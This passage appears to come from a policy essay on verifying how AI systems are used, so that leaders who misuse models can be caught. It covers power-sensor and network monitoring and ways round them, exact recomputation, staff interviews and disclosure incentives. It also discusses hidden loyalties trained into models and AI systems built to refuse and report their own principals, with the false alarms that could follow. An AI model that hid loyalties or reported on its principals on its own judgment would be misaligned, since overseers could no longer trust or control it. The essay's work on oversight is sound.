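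**Power sensors** can show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and trained a program to recognise the current when the chip was idle or answering requests. The program was given no examples of AI training, but it detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among declared requests, typically within three seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a similar test for a whole data centre, based on the regular rhythm that training gives its power use.

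These sensors could help against hidden loyalties, because someone would have to train the loyalty into a model. They would help much less with secret instructions. If an executive asked a model to profile journalists, the current they measure would look much the same as it does for permitted work.

False alarms could also be a problem. Kimpson's program raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have over 11,000 false alarms an hour. However, one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and inspectors could require alarms from several chips before they acted.

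**Network monitoring** may be more useful for catching instructions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that covers every link between a data centre and the outside world and passes on hashes of the traffic instead of the traffic itself. The design focuses on requests from outside customers. If the device also covered the company's own offices, an executive's request would leave a hash with no matching record at the gateway.

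The executive could avoid the device by working inside the data centre, or by having someone carry the results out on a memory stick. The paper says that its device prevents the results from being removed over the network, but does not directly prevent secret work. The paper suggests adding devices on the links between chips, and leaves physical searches for hidden transmitters to others.

**Repeat computation** can expose work hidden inside declared work. Models usually process requests in batches, so a company could add an extra request to a batch and leave it out of the log. Tiny rounding differences make this hard to catch, because the auditor has to accept an approximate match. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that auditors can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on a different type of NVIDIA chip, if they have the right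 details of the original run and the software avoids certain operations. The rounding errors then reflect the hardware and software used, and can also depend on the rest of the batch, so an extra request might cause a mismatch. Repeat computation still cannot find a model running on a machine that the company never declared.

Keeping track of the model would help with undeclared machines. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest guarding the weights so that they can't leave one data centre, then watching that data centre closely. This would also protect the weights from theft, so the company has its own reason to do it. But this approach can't undo an earlier leak, and a minister could still use a freely available model.

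### Asking the people who would know

The least technical way to find unrecorded use is to ask employees. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet staff regularly in person, since an employer could block or watch other channels. Employees would see some of the company's claims in confidence, so they could tell if one was false. Rewards and anonymity would encourage them to speak up, and separate interviews might reveal inconsistencies in their accounts.

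This method depends on how many people know about the misuse. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret training project would probably need many accomplices. A chief executive may not need any to misuse a model by typing instructions into it. AI will also do more of the engineering in future, so fewer people will witness misuse. Davidson and colleagues similarly fear that AI will replace people who could refuse to take part in a coup.

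Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody would have to disable that behaviour before misusing the system, which would restore at least one potential human witness. But an AI system that reports its principal could also raise false alarms, and few leaders would want one in confidential meetings.

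### How ready the methods are

Most published estimates concern treaties between countries, but the equipment would be similar.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Most methods for checking AI agreements | Years of research needed |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Whistleblowing and interviews | Possible with relatively little preparation |
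| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Checks that use chips, network devices and sensors | Probably possible to evade until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Rules on what data centres compute | Not verifiable then, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | AAL-4 | Possibly late 2027, with enough investment |
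| Ansari, April 2026 | Tamper-resistant meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing simple checking devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where private computations could run. The estimate in the table assumes that governments make a serious effort.

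The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic beside the others. Ansari's figures, added together, imply that built-in meters would not become widespread until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. An audit of one company could happen before chips change worldwide, but it would still need devices that nobody has yet tested against someone determined to cheat. The estimates are also less independent than they appear, because Miles Brundage is an author of three of the five works.

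Inspectors could start before the monitoring equipment is ready, since physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise. Such access is a lot to ask of a foreign rival, but a country could require it of companies on its own territory. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. This standard seems reasonable for monitoring leaders too, since many would hesitate to order tampering that an inspector might discover a month later.

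### When silence looks guilty

Even a working system needs the audited party's cooperation. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why people might cooperate without being forced to. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers, but cannot fake the proof. If proof costs nothing, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent.

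Suppose ten AI companies have each carried out a different number of forbidden instructions, from 0 to 9. Each knows its own number and can prove it for free. The public at first assumes that a silent company has the average, 4.5. The five companies with 0 to 4 can improve their reputations by publishing, so they do. The public now knows that the silent companies have between 5 and 9, with an average of 7, which gives those with 5 and 6 a reason to publish. The average among the rest rises to 8, so the company with 7 publishes, and then the company with 8. Only the company with 9 is left, and the public can infer its number even if it stays silent.

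The argument fails if proving the number does a company enough harm. Suppose the harm equals that of being suspected of two more forbidden instructions. The companies with 0 to 4 still publish. But the company with 5 gains nothing, because publishing would harm it as much as being suspected of 7, which is what the public already suspects. Half the companies therefore stay silent, and the public cannot tell which of them is worst. A frontier AI company can afford an audit costing several million dollars a year, so the risk of exposing its secrets probably matters more than the price.

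When ministries have innocent reasons for secrecy, a refusal to be checked is weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose there are 105 ministries, five of which have misused AI and refuse to be checked. If half of the 100 innocent ministries also refuse, to protect state secrets, only 5 of the 55 refusals (9%) come from guilty ministries. If a method of checking that protects those secrets persuades all but two of the innocent ministries to accept, 5 of the 7 refusals (71%) come from guilty ones. Privacy techniques could therefore help an overseer even when guilty ministries refuse them, because the techniques remove the best excuse for refusing.

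An overseer can learn something from a ministry's silence only if innocent ministries trust the technique to protect them and have evidence to prove their innocence. A ministry that deletes its records after 30 days can truthfully say that it has no evidence either way, so the overseer would need a rule about keeping records. Unrecorded use is a harder case. Until someone can prove that the records are complete, innocent leaders can't distinguish themselves from guilty ones, and an overseer can learn nothing from a leader's silence about unrecorded use.

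Suspicion also has to have consequences. A company under suspicion may lose customers, but a government with a secure majority or control of the courts can ignore its critics, much as the United States and Russia abandoned warhead inspections without any obvious penalty.

Overseers can turn the economists' argument into a formal rule. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as existing auditing standards allow, and they want a fair process for settling disagreements. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume that a country has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. Under such a rule, the overseer does not have to prove what the secret records contain.

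### Volunteers, laws and rivals

A company might volunteer for checks to win customers or get cheaper insurance. The best time to ask for them is probably before anyone has done anything wrong, when leaders don't yet know what the records will show. But Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers don't sell to businesses, or don't release products at all, so customers have little influence over them. A leader who plans to misuse a model can also cancel a voluntary audit first.

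Laws are harder to escape. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by buying AI for sensitive work only from audited companies, and discuss wider legal requirements as a further step. To check ministers, a parliament could refuse to fund a ministry's AI systems unless the gateway and the commitments were in place. The ministry should not write those terms, because it would be deciding how closely to watch its own leaders.

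Legal powers can also be abused. A president who controlled the overseer could use the records to spy on companies and rival politicians. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The enclave in the combined design could likewise be built to run a new question only after the company, a court and a parliamentary committee have all approved it, although the court should be able to overrule the company.

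Rivals have a different reason to accept checks, since each wants to check the other. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but neither dares to go first. They note that better missile verification helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons possible. They also designed their proposals to cover secret military and intelligence uses of AI, because a future treaty might need to cover them. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make such rules credible without forcing countries or companies to expose their secrets.

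A rival has a strong motive to inspect and can punish violations by ceasing to comply itself. However, it will look mainly for things that threaten it. China might want to know whether the United States was secretly training a more powerful model, but it would have little reason to care whether an American official had used AI to harass a local newspaper. Competing companies might help catch sabotage against one another, but they would also like to see each other's secrets and could agree to overlook practices that benefit them all.

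Political parties within a country may be better placed to check its leaders. A governing party that expects to lose an election someday has a reason to accept a gateway that will also record its opponents when they take office. Each party could keep its own copy of the commitments and nominate one member of the intermediary's staff. A leader who does not intend to leave office has the least reason to accept the gateway, so a country would do better to set up the system before it has such a leader.
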